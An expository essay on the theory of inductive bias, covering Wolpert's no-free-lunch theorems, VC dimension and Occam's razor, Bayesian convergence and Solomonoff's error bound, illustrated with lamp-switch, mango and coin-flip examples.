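A test measures how well a bias has done on one collection of cases, but a theorem can cover every possible collection, so it might show whether people can trust a bias in advance. The best-known results are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. They imply that no learner beats any other on average across all the problems they might face. Other theorems do give some learners guarantees, and researchers have argued ever since about how the two kinds of result fit together.

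### Every learner averages one and a half

Counting proves the basic result for the three-switch lamp. At each unseen setting, the lamp is lit under four of the eight surviving rules and dark under the other four, so any prediction is right under half of them. Averaged over the eight rules, a learner gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 of the three unseen settings right.

We can check this by counting how many of the learner's three predictions are right under each of the eight rules. All three are right under one rule, two are right under three rules, one is right under another three, and none are right under the last, so the average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5. The average is the same whether the learner prefers short rules, prefers long rules or always predicts a dark lamp, because it doesn't depend on how the predictions were chosen.

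Other observations wouldn't help either. The five settings can come out in 32 ways, and each leaves eight ways to fill in the rest, which accounts for all 256 possible rules. A learner may respond differently to each of the 32 patterns, but it averages 1.5 within each group of eight and therefore 1.5 overall. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the same count for a learner that classifies bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not by temperature, colour and smell. Wolpert's theorem extends the result to any finite number of cases and to labels that are partly random. It applies when learners are scored only on cases they haven't seen and every mistake counts equally. With other ways of scoring mistakes, some learners can do better on average than others.

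The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between methods. In cross-validation, a scientist with several learning programs holds back part of the data, trains each program on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second scientist who keeps the program with the most errors. Each scientist's procedure turns data into predictions, so each counts as a learner, and by the theorem both have the same average performance. Wolpert doesn't expect anyone to copy the second scientist, and he admits that it is hard even to construct problems on which that scientist does better. He objects that nobody has formally stated what one must assume about the world to prefer the first.

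### The fit between a learner and its problems

Wolpert considers the tie less important than the formula behind it, which shows what would break the tie. The formula is an inner product, meaning that one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list describes the learner and gives its score under each possible rule. The second describes the world and gives the probability of each rule once the data are in:

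expected score = sum over all rules of (score if the rule is true) × (probability of the rule, given the data)

The table shows this calculation for the lamp learner that picks the shortest rule, and so predicts dark for 010 and lit for 100 and 111. In the first world, all eight rules are equally likely. In the second, each additional mention of a switch halves a rule's probability, and in the third, each additional mention doubles it.

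| True rule | Right answers | Equal probabilities | Short rules likelier | Long rules likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule of length 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 16/34 | 1/61 |
| One of the three rules of length 3 | 2 | 3/8 | 12/34 | 12/61 |
| One of the two rules of length 4 | 1 | 2/8 | 4/34 | 16/61 |
| The first is on, and exactly one of the other two is on (length 5) | 1 | 1/8 | 1/34 | 16/61 |
| The other rule of length 5 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/34 | 16/61 |
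| **Expected score** | | **1.50** | **2.26** | **0.97** |

The learner is the same in every column, and only the probabilities change. A learner that made the opposite prediction at each unseen setting would score 1.50, 0.74 and 2.03.

Wolpert points out that someone who defends a learner has to argue that the probabilities of different problems are unequal in the direction that suits that learner. It is not enough to show that they are unequal, though people often dismiss the no-free-lunch theorems on that ground. In the last column, long rules are much more likely than short ones, and the preference for short rules does worse than a coin toss.

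Researchers seldom write down the probabilities of the problem instances they want to solve. Wolpert gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, on which people have spent thousands of working years. He presumes that this work has fitted the algorithms to the instances that interest researchers, even though the probabilities of those instances remain implicit.

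### What the uniform average assumes

Giving all 256 lamp rules the same weight amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide whether the lamp is on at each setting. Even observing seven settings would then give no information about the eighth. Rao and colleagues made this criticism in 1995, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote their description of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all learners tie in such a universe.

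The uniform average makes a very strong assumption about patterns, even though it treats every rule alike. Suppose the observations form an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Someone who gives equal probability to all sequences of the same length is certain that half the digits will be 1s in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, calls this a strong bias. It is the same prior as the separate coin tosses in the urn example, where no draw ever changed a prediction.

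In 1996, Wolpert replied to the objection that the true distribution of problems isn't uniform. He argued that many distributions are possible and that, averaged over all of them, every learner still does equally well. He concluded that anyone who relies on a learner has to show that the true distribution suits it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to the possible distributions, and that the equal weighting of distributions needs the same defence. They also ask what the probability of a learning problem means. If it is a degree of belief, no one has to spread belief evenly, and philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance requires a uniform prior. If it is a physical chance, Wolpert has to explain what process generates learning problems, and they think the burden of proof is his.

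This seems right as a reply to the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that one cannot prove a learner reliable without assuming something about the problems it will face. Wolpert now puts more weight on the weaker claim, and says he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and does not advocate it.

### Failure without averages

The modest claim doesn't require an average. For any lamp learner, some rule makes all three of its predictions wrong, while a different learner would get all three right under the same rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the sound lesson of the theorems to be that a learner relying on data alone will fail on some problems, including some on which another learner succeeds.

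Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results of this kind for learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before it appears. Suppose a learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, the sequence matches its predictions, so the digits up to that point determine all the rest. There are only as many finite openings as there are whole numbers, so each learner can succeed on at most that many sequences. It fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity.

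Belot also proves "evil twin" results, which show that every learner has a rival that succeeds on an entirely separate set of sequences. He further proves that for every learner, there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that results of this second kind go against Wolpert's claim that learners are equivalent, because some learners are better than others, although none is best.

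Belot's comparison of infinities counts logically possible sequences, not how often anyone meets them. Almost all of these sequences have no pattern that a program could compute, and a harbour master's tide predictions are no less accurate because his method fails on those. Belot does find that failure is still typical, in a more technical sense, among sequences that a program could generate, but this result doesn't measure how often anyone meets them either.

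### Learners that take a bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more fundamentally to how the no-free-lunch theorems represent a learner. The theorems treat a learner as a function that turns data into predictions, but many standard methods also need a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. A model can be a set of candidate rules or a prior, so it is an inductive bias. The method is a general procedure for using whatever bias it receives, and one can ask how well it does that.

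Harman and Kulkarni's learner, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on its data from a given set, uses a method of this sort called empirical risk minimization. The true risk of a rule is the probability that it errs on a new case from the environment. If the set contains *N* rules and the learner has *n* cases, drawn independently from that environment, then on average over the samples it might have received:

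true risk of the chosen rule ≤ lowest true risk in the set + √(ln *N* / 2*n*)

With 1,000 rules and 5,000 cases, the last term is about 0.026. If the best rule in the set errs on 10% of new cases and the worst on 70%, the method will choose a rule that errs on at most 12.6% on average. By the same mathematics, a perverse method that picks the rule with the most errors on the data will choose one that errs on at least 67.4% on average. Neither figure depends on which rules are good. Whatever set of rules someone starts with, they have a reason to prefer the first method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this kind of reason a model-relative justification.

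Cross-validation can be defended in a similar way, with a list of programs in place of the set of rules. So can a Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior and updates it on the data. If the prior states what a person really believes, that person should expect no other method to make fewer errors.

Wolpert's proof that all methods tie is consistent with the perverse method being so much worse, because the bound compares a method with the best rule in its set. If every labeling is equally likely and there are very many possible cases, the best and worst rules in the set will both err about half the time, so both methods will have error rates near 50%. When the last term of the bound is tiny, the perverse method can win only if the best rule in the set is barely better than random guessing.

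Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind count cases the learner has already seen, and that they hold the true rule fixed while averaging over data sets, although in practice people know the data and not the rule. The first objection matters little for realistic problems. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald with 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million training cases, leaving out the seen cases changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

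The second complaint belongs to an old dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, and it has some merit. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) concedes that the guarantee describes the method before it is given any data. The guarantee implies nothing about the particular rule that results, except that a reliable method chose it.

None of this justifies the model itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking why a set of rules was a sensible choice soon leads back to Hume's problem. A reviewer of their paper also objected that empirical risk minimization has its own bias, since it assumes that rules that did well in the past will continue to do so. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but answer that this assumption is provably sound if all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Their defence is also weaker for neural networks, because much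 of a network's bias comes from gradient descent, which makes method and model hard to separate.

### Two parts of a learner's error

The set of rules someone supplies can be too narrow or too wide. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this with the example of a buyer at the market in Groningen who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will be good. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other. In one simple class of rules, each rule is a straight line across the square, and the mangoes on one side of the line are classified as good.

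The empirical error of a line is the fraction of the mangoes already tasted that it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets the next mango wrong. Suppose the best of all possible lines has a true risk of 12%, and the buyer, going by a sample, settles on a line with a true risk of 15%. The risk then splits into two parts:

true risk of the chosen rule (15%) = approximation error (12%) + estimation error (3%)

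Approximation error is the risk of the best rule in the class. If the good mangoes form a round patch in the middle of the square, every line will do badly and this error will be large. Estimation error is the extra risk from picking a rule based on a sample. A class that also contained circles would lower the approximation error, but with more rules to choose from, the buyer would be more likely to pick one that fitted the sample by luck.

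### When a class carries a guarantee

Capacity measures how flexibly a class of rules can fit arbitrary data. The standard measure for yes/no problems is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a group of cases if, for every way of labeling them, it contains a rule that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Straight lines can shatter three mangoes at the corners of a triangle but can't shatter any four, so their VC dimension is 3. The eight lamp rules that fit the observations shatter the three unseen settings, so we can't infer anything about those settings from the observations alone.

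A class carries a uniform guarantee if, for any margin ε and any small probability δ, there is a sample size at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, all rules in the class have empirical errors within ε of their true risks. The same sample size has to work in every environment. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's central result is that a class carries this guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg gives the quantitative version, in which the required sample size grows in proportion to (VC dimension + ln 1/δ)/ε².

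The lamp argument also shows why infinite capacity rules out the guarantee. For any sample size *n*, a class of infinite capacity shatters some group of 2*n* cases. If cases are drawn from this group with equal probability, a sample of *n* leaves at least half of the group unseen. Averaged over all labelings, the learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong, which is at least a quarter of the whole group. The learner must do at least this badly on some labeling, even though the class contains a rule that fits that labeling perfectly. A larger *n* doesn't help, because the class shatters larger groups as well. The uniform average is used only to prove that a bad labeling exists, so the argument doesn't assume that all labelings are equally likely.

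### Simple classes in a complicated world

Sterkenburg defends Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, without assuming that the truth tends to be simple, as people who recommend the principle often seem to. To guarantee low estimation error, someone has to express their assumptions as a class of finite capacity, and the lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. If a class of low capacity counts as simple, this is a reason to prefer simple classes, and it holds in every environment. Even in a very complicated world, the theorem guarantees that a learner using a simple class will find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class.

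As Harman and Kulkarni warned, that rule may still be poor, because the guarantee doesn't cover approximation error. A class whose only member is "every mango is good" has a VC dimension of zero and no estimation error, but it is useless to the buyer. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that such theorems help only if, "by good fortune", one of the rules chosen in advance fits. Sterkenburg agrees. On his account, the theory gives people a reason to prefer simplicity, which they have to weigh against what they already know about the problem.

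The guarantee does make a bad class easier to detect. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if every rule's empirical error is close to its true risk, a class with no good rules will do visibly badly on the training data. This check doesn't work for the lamp learner with all 256 rules available, because some rule will fit any data it receives.

People often know too little to commit to one small class. With Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization, they can instead use several classes, though they must still choose the classes and order them by capacity. They score each rule by adding its empirical error to a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class, then pick the rule with the lowest total. This replaces a restriction bias with a preference bias, because rules from the larger classes remain available but are penalized more.

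The philosopher Kevin Kelly rejects the whole approach because he thinks Occam's razor should lead to true theories, whereas these theorems concern passive prediction. He also objects that people who act on a prediction can change the environment it came from. Sterkenburg accepts both points as limits of the framework, and admits that the bounds are often loose because they have to hold even in the worst possible environment. The guarantee requires finite capacity, but large neural networks often predict well without meeting that condition in any useful form.

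### Simple in which language?

Capacity is a property of a class of rules, but people usually apply Occam's razor to one hypothesis at a time, and the theorems don't directly support this. Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that his results on simplicity would have been the same for any other set with the same number of hypotheses. Under the bound above, a thousand long rules fixed in advance have at least as good a guarantee as the thousand shortest.

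Which single hypothesis is simplest also depends on the choice of language. Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the classic illustration. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

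"Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by defining a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. People who grew up with these two words would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise".

The same trick works for the lamp. Let "alpha" mean the first switch when the third is on and the second switch when the third is off, and let "beta" mean the other of those two switches. In this language, the shortest rule that fits the five observations is "alpha is on". That rule has length 4 in the original language, while "the first switch is on" becomes "alpha is on (if the third is on); beta is on (if the third is off)", which also has length 4. A learner that prefers short rules will predict a dark lamp at 010 and a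 lit one at 100 if its rules are written in the original language, and the reverse if they are written in terms of alpha and beta.

Counting adjustable numbers doesn't give a neutral measure either. Sterkenburg discusses the family of sine curves sin(α*x*), which has a single adjustable number, α. Suppose each curve labels a point good where it is above zero and bad where it is below. Then some choice of α gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 any combination of labels. To find it, one starts with 1, adds 10 if the first point should be bad, 100 if the second should be and 1,000 if the third should be, and multiplies the total by π. For example, making only the first and third points bad requires α = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π. The three values of α*x* are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and their sines are negative, positive and negative. The pattern extends to any number of points, so the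 family has infinite capacity and carries no uniform guarantee. Straight lines have more adjustable numbers but a VC dimension of only 3.

Sterkenburg trusts capacity more than description length because a set of rules has the same capacity however people describe its rules. He doesn't claim that capacity is the only sensible meaning of "simple". Vapnik understood Occam's razor as advice to use few adjustable numbers. He found that the theorems don't support that advice, so he suggested that the theory should perhaps discard the razor.

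### Norton and the role of local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that any general rule or formal scheme can separate good inductive inferences from bad ones. In his material theory of induction, facts about the subject justify an inference. A few samples of bismuth are enough to establish its melting point, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. A few samples of wax establish much less, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference in their strength comes from the chemistry. On this view, preferring simpler hypotheses is justified only where facts about the subject make them more likely to be accurate.

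Norton thinks his theory also answers Hume, who supposed that all inductive inferences rest on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Elliott Sober, another philosopher of science, identified a logical error in this supposition. Even if every inference needs an assumption, they needn't all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that different inferences rest on different local facts, but doubt that this defeats the sceptic, because each local fact needs support from an earlier inference with assumptions of its own.

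They disagree with Norton about general rules. The no-free-lunch theorems do rule out a universal method that uses only data, but a method that also takes local assumptions as input can be fully general. Empirical risk minimization is one such method.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also reply to Norton on simplicity. The advice to keep capacity low, or to accept a somewhat worse fit in return for lower capacity, follows from theorems that don't assume simpler classes are more accurate, so people can take it without believing this about their subject. The reply succeeds against the claim that the advice tacitly assumes a simple world. But the theorems assume that all cases are independent draws from one distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Whether that assumption holds for mangoes at one market or for patients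 at two hospitals is a local fact of the sort Norton has in mind.

Local facts must also determine which simple class to use. One lamp learner might consider only three rules, that the lamp is lit when the first, the second or the third switch is on. Another might use alpha and beta in place of the first two switches. The two classes have the same capacity and the same guarantee, and each contains a rule that fits all five observations, but those rules disagree about 010 and 100. The best reason to trust the first class is that electricians wire lamps to switches rather than to alpha or beta.

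## What theorems say about correcting a bias with data

Someone who doesn't know how electricians wire lamps may start with a bad bias and want to know whether data can correct it. This question is easiest to answer for a Bayesian learner, because we can calculate exactly how far each observation moves it from its prior.

### Thirty-six flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. A learner thinks the chance of heads is either 50% or 80%, and favours 50% by 1,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each flip multiplies the odds for 80% by the probability of the result if the chance of heads is 80%, divided by its probability if the chance is 50%. A head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

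Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A head adds ln 1.6, or 0.470, to the case for 80%, and a tail takes away 0.916. (The units are nats, after the natural logarithm.) Since 80% of flips are heads, the average evidence per flip is

0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 ≈ 0.193 nats

The learner's initial preference is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats in the other direction. Since 6.91 / 0.193 ≈ 36, it typically takes about 36 flips to make the odds even and another 36 to make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

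With only 36 flips, the learner's conclusion depends a good deal on luck. Neither 26 heads nor 31 would be surprising, but after 26 the learner still favours 50% by 47 to 1, while after 31 it favours 80% by 22 to 1.

The average evidence per flip is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the false hypothesis. The table shows how strongly this affects the number of flips needed to correct a bias. Each row has a different true chance of heads, and the learner considers only that chance and 50%. The last three columns give the approximate number of flips that bring the odds to even, for three strengths of initial preference for 50%.

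| True chance of heads | Evidence per flip (nats) | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.193 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 114 | 343 | 686 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 11,500 | 34,500 | 69,100 |

Raising the odds from 1,000 to 1 to a million to 1 only doubles the number of flips needed, while changing the coin's true probability from 80% to 51% multiplies it by nearly a thousand. But a learner that mistakes 51% for 50% makes much better predictions than one that mistakes 80% for 50%, so in this example the errors that take longest to correct do the least harm.

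### Where more flips don't help

A learner that is certain the coin is fair gives the 80% hypothesis a probability of zero, and multiplying that by 1.6 leaves it at zero. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* (2017) uses a learner like this to show how a bias can prevent someone from learning from evidence.

A learner that considers only 50% and 60% can't reach the true value. Each flip adds an average of about 0.101 nats of evidence for 60% over 50%, so the data overcome a 1,000 to 1 preference for 50% in about 68 flips. After 1,000 flips, the learner will typically favour 60% by around 10⁴¹ to 1, so it is almost certain of a false value. The remaining error is approximation error, which more flips can't reduce.

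Such a learner settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which may not be the numerically closest one. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the learner can choose only between 50% and 99%, it settles on 50%, although 99% is closer to 80%. The 99% hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 1%, so every tail counts heavily against it, and one flip in five is a tail.

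Data also can't correct a bias towards a false hypothesis if the true one assigns the same probabilities to every case in training. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time when flipped but only 50% of the time when spun on a table. A learner considers this hypothesis and a false one, that the chance is 80% either way, and initially favours the false one by 1,000 to 1. If all its data come from flips, both hypotheses give every result the same probability, so the odds never change. After a million flips, the learner still favours the false hypothesis by 1,000 to 1.

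As in the house where nobody used setting 100, nothing in the learner's record suggests a mistake. If people then start spinning the coin, which is a distribution shift, the forecast depends only on the learner's original preference. (A neural network that relies on a shortcut is in much the same position.) About 31 spins would bring the odds to even. If one training case in a hundred had been a spin, the learner would have needed about 3,100 cases to reach even odds, most of them flips with no bearing on the question.

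In the example, the learner could at least have asked for spins. Belot mentions someone who tries to work out a coin's denomination from a record of heads and tails, but no such record could contain the answer.

### What Bayesian learners can count on

A convergence theorem gives conditions under which data do help. Suppose a learner has a finite or countable list of hypotheses about independent coin flips, each stating a fixed chance of heads, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the learner gives the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero, and every rival states a different chance of heads, then with probability 1 the learner's probability for the true hypothesis approaches 1. The same holds for other kinds of observation if the cases that keep turning up distinguish the true hypothesis from each rival. The learner that was certain of 50% and the one that considered only 50% and 60% gave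 the true hypothesis zero prior probability. The learner that saw only flips gave it some, but its data couldn't distinguish the hypotheses.

A more general version doesn't require the flips to be independent. For almost any question about an endless sequence of observations, a Bayesian learner's probability for an answer approaches 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences that the learner's prior gives probability zero. This set can be very large. The learner that is certain of a fair coin gives probability zero to the set of all sequences in which 80% of the flips are heads, so it can fail on every one of them without contradicting the theorem.

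The general theorem also needs an axiom called countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Some probability theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, denied that rational people must obey it. Without it, a learner could give probability 1/2 to "the coin always lands heads" and 1/2 to "a tail comes up eventually", yet give zero probability to the first tail arriving on any particular flip. Any finite run of heads would then have probability 1 under both hypotheses. If the coin does always land heads, the learner's probability for this will stay at 1/2 however many flips they see.

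Philosophers have used convergence theorems to argue that Bayesian learning leads to the truth, so the status of the countable additivity axiom matters to them. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, quote Juhl and Kelly's complaint that people treat countable additivity as a technical convenience when it is really "a powerful axiom for scientific realism".

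They also show how hard it is to do without the axiom. With it, one can exclude a set of sequences with as small a probability as one likes so that, for each margin of error, there is a single number of flips after which the learner's probability is within that margin of the truth on all the remaining sequences. Nielsen claimed in 2021 that two weaker conditions were enough to guarantee this. Khan and colleagues construct a prior that meets both conditions and converges to the truth with probability 1, but does not have this property.

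### Solomonoff's bound

Even with a timetable, convergence may be too slow to be of any use. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of algorithmic probability, published a limit on a learner's total error. A version of it applies to any Bayesian learner with a countable list of hypotheses. The learner forecasts the next flip by averaging the forecasts of its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Its error on a flip is the squared gap between its forecast and the true chance, counted once for heads and once for tails. Added up over an endless series of flips, and averaged over luck:

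total squared error ≤ ln(1 / prior probability of the true hypothesis)

The learner that favours 50% over 80% by 1,000 to 1 gives the truth a probability of 1/1,001, so its total error is at most 6.9. Its first forecasts are very close to 50%, and each has an error of about 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. At that rate the total would reach 6.9 in about 38 flips, so the forecasts must improve soon.

In the proof, the learner's averaged forecast gives every sequence at least 1/1,001 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The natural logarithm of the true hypothesis's probability divided by the learner's is therefore at most ln 1,001, or about 6.9. The average of this logarithm is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each flip, and each divergence is at least as large as the squared error on that flip.

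Solomonoff's learner considers every process that a computer program could generate and weights each in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The learner's total error is at most about 0.69*K*. If the shortest program for the true process is 100 bits long, the errors over an infinite future add up to no more than about 69. An endless run of 1s has a very short program, so the learner learns to predict it particularly fast. Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the bound the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that the bound holds for any computable environment.

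The bound shows that a preference for simplicity can correct itself in any world that a computer could simulate, but *K*, like the length of a lamp rule, depends on the language. If "80%" takes ten more bits to write than "50%", the learner will favour 50% by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, which is almost exactly the bias of the learner in the coin example. Programs can always be translated from one language to another, so the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translating program. This constant makes no difference in the infinite long run, but it can be arbitrarily large. A learner whose language gives the true chance a long enough description could need more flips than anyone will ever make.

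Nobody can run Solomonoff's method either. Finding the shortest program for a process requires knowing what every shorter program does, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can even determine which programs finish. A computable substitute can't have the same guarantee. Suppose a machine runs the substitute before each flip, then shows tails if the forecast for heads is 50% or more and heads otherwise. The machine's sequence is computable because the substitute is, but every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points, so the total error grows without limit.

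Approximations may still be good enough for ordinary purposes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies learners, such as trained neural networks, whose average loss is slightly above the ideal. If the gap is 0.01 bits, the extra squared error is at most about 0.007 when averaged over processes drawn from the training prior. But for a single process, the extra error can be roughly the gap divided by that process's prior probability, or about ten million for a process with a prior probability of one in a billion.

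The reason is that an approximate learner can predict badly after an opening that almost never occurs in training and lose very little on average. In the rare process, that opening may occur every time. Li and Teng conclude that good average performance can coexist with very poor performance on rare tasks. If designers devote a tenth of training to an important but rare family of tasks, the bound on the average error for that family depends on the tenth and no longer on the family's original rarity. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked.)

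### When every hypothesis is false

The learner restricted to 50% and 60% found the better of its two hypotheses. But Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that a Bayesian learner may fail to find the best of its hypotheses within a reasonable time.

In the main experiments, the learner could use up to 50 inputs to predict a number. The number was the sum of the first four inputs, each multiplied by 0.1, plus random noise. Under all of the learner's hypotheses, the noise was equally large everywhere. When this was true, the learner did very well.

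Grünwald and van Ommen then made the assumption false. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin, and on heads they set all the inputs and the output to exactly zero. These points had no noise and fit the correct rule exactly. The learner still favored hypotheses with far too many inputs, although one with exactly the right coefficients was available. It predicted badly and overestimated its accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed much larger ones with 100 inputs to choose from than with 50.

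They use a coin to explain part of the trouble. Suppose the coin is fair, but a learner considers only two chances of heads, 20% and 80%, and gives them equal prior probabilities. The two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, there is about a one-in-three chance that the numbers of heads and tails will differ by at least 100, in which case the learner will favour one hypothesis by at least 4¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the true chance is 60%, the 80% hypothesis is better and eventually wins. After 50 flips, however, the learner still has about a 10% chance of not favouring it, which would almost never happen if the true chance were 80%. With very many false hypotheses, there is a good chance that a bad one will be ahead by luck.

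A weighted average of false hypotheses can give the data more probability than the best single hypothesis does. A learner that averages may therefore do very well on the logarithmic score, which Bayes' rule uses to weight hypotheses. But it does badly on squared error, which someone who wanted accurate predictions would probably care about.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, gives the data less weight. It raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to an observation to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. To choose the rate, it goes through the data in order and picks the one at which the learner would have best predicted each next observation. At a rate of 0.4, roughly the value it chose in one illustration, the original coin learner would need about 90 flips to reach even odds instead of 36. In the main experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the assumptions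 were right and far better when they were wrong. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods didn't work.

The evidence comes from simulations that Grünwald and van Ommen describe as "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data behave like this. But the convergence theorem requires the truth to be among the hypotheses, and that requirement is rarely met exactly, because almost every statistical model is false in some respect.

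### Questions that no method is sure to settle

Since nobody can learn without any bias, Belot asks which biases are acceptable. A natural answer is those that enough evidence would correct. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1. One rule estimates it by the share of heads so far, which is 29/36 after 29 heads in 36 flips. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the heads and two to the flips, which gives 30/38. Both rules always produce fractions, so neither can ever state an irrational chance exactly. But their estimates are practically certain to get closer and closer to the truth, and Belot takes this to be a more sensible standard than requiring an exact estimate.

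He then describes problems where even that is out of reach. Suppose the results can form any endless sequence of heads and tails, with no fixed chance behind them. The learner must say after each flip whether the share of heads will tend to exactly one half. Any finite record is consistent with both answers. For any method of answering, someone can construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Alternate heads and tails until the method answers "yes". If it never does, the alternation continues forever, the share tends to one half, and the method has failed.
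2. Show only heads until the method answers "no". If it never does, the heads continue forever, the share tends to 1, and the method has failed.
3. Go back to the alternation, and repeat.

If the method keeps changing its answer, it never settles on the truth, whatever the truth about the resulting sequence is.

Data may correct a method's bias on one question but not on another. For example, two learners each guess an endless sequence of coin flips. Their guesses always match the flips seen so far, but one learner assumes that the remaining flips will alternate, and the other that they will all be tails. Both are eventually right about any opening stretch of the true sequence. But whatever flips they have seen, the first learner's guess implies that the long-run share of heads is one half, and the second's implies that it is zero.

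Belot thinks this is embarrassing for Bayesians. The convergence theorem makes them certain that they will answer the question about the share of heads correctly, although a sequence exists on which they fail. He argues that Bayesian approaches therefore rule out humility in some situations where failure is typical. In *Gravity and GRACE* (2022), he also argues against the view that scientific methods lead everyone ever closer to the truth on any question within their scope.

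One reply is that the sequence in the proof comes from an adversary who watches the method and chooses each flip to defeat it. The proof refutes a guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect failure when nobody is choosing the flips that way. A Bayesian can also give up countable additivity, which Khan and colleagues say the dispute depends on. The learner that couldn't tell whether a tail would ever arrive was humble in the way Belot wants, since it assigned a probability of one-half to never finding out.

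### The route with the fewest retractions

A learner can be guaranteed to reach the truth eventually and still believe almost anything in the meantime. Formal learning theorists have tried to narrow the options by asking which methods reach the truth with the fewest retractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised 2026) explains how this criterion leads to a defence of simplicity.

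Suppose a coin has landed heads every time so far, and it will either always land heads or switch to tails for good at some flip. A learner that predicts "always heads" will retract at most once, when the first tail appears. Another learner predicts that the switch will come at the third flip. If the third flip is heads, this learner has to retract. If heads continue, it must eventually predict "always heads", or it will never find the truth if the coin does always land heads. A tail could then force it to retract again.

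The theory generalizes this by ranking hypotheses. A hypothesis has rank 0 if some finite record would prove it true, given the possibilities considered. For example, a record of two heads followed by a tail proves that the switch came at the third flip. Once those hypotheses are excluded, any hypothesis that some finite record would then prove has rank 1, and so on. "Always heads" has rank 1, and a higher rank counts as simpler. According to the theorem, a method minimizes its worst-case number of retractions only if every hypothesis it commits to is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data. The method may also withhold judgment.

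This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. Kevin Kelly, one of its main advocates, compares a fixed bias to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but isn't a reliable way to tell it. Unlike Solomonoff's ranking, this one is the same in every language, because it depends only on what a record would prove. Oliver Schulte applied the idea to particle physics with a method that looks for conservation laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. The laws it found made the same predictions as the standard ones, which include the conservation of electric charge.

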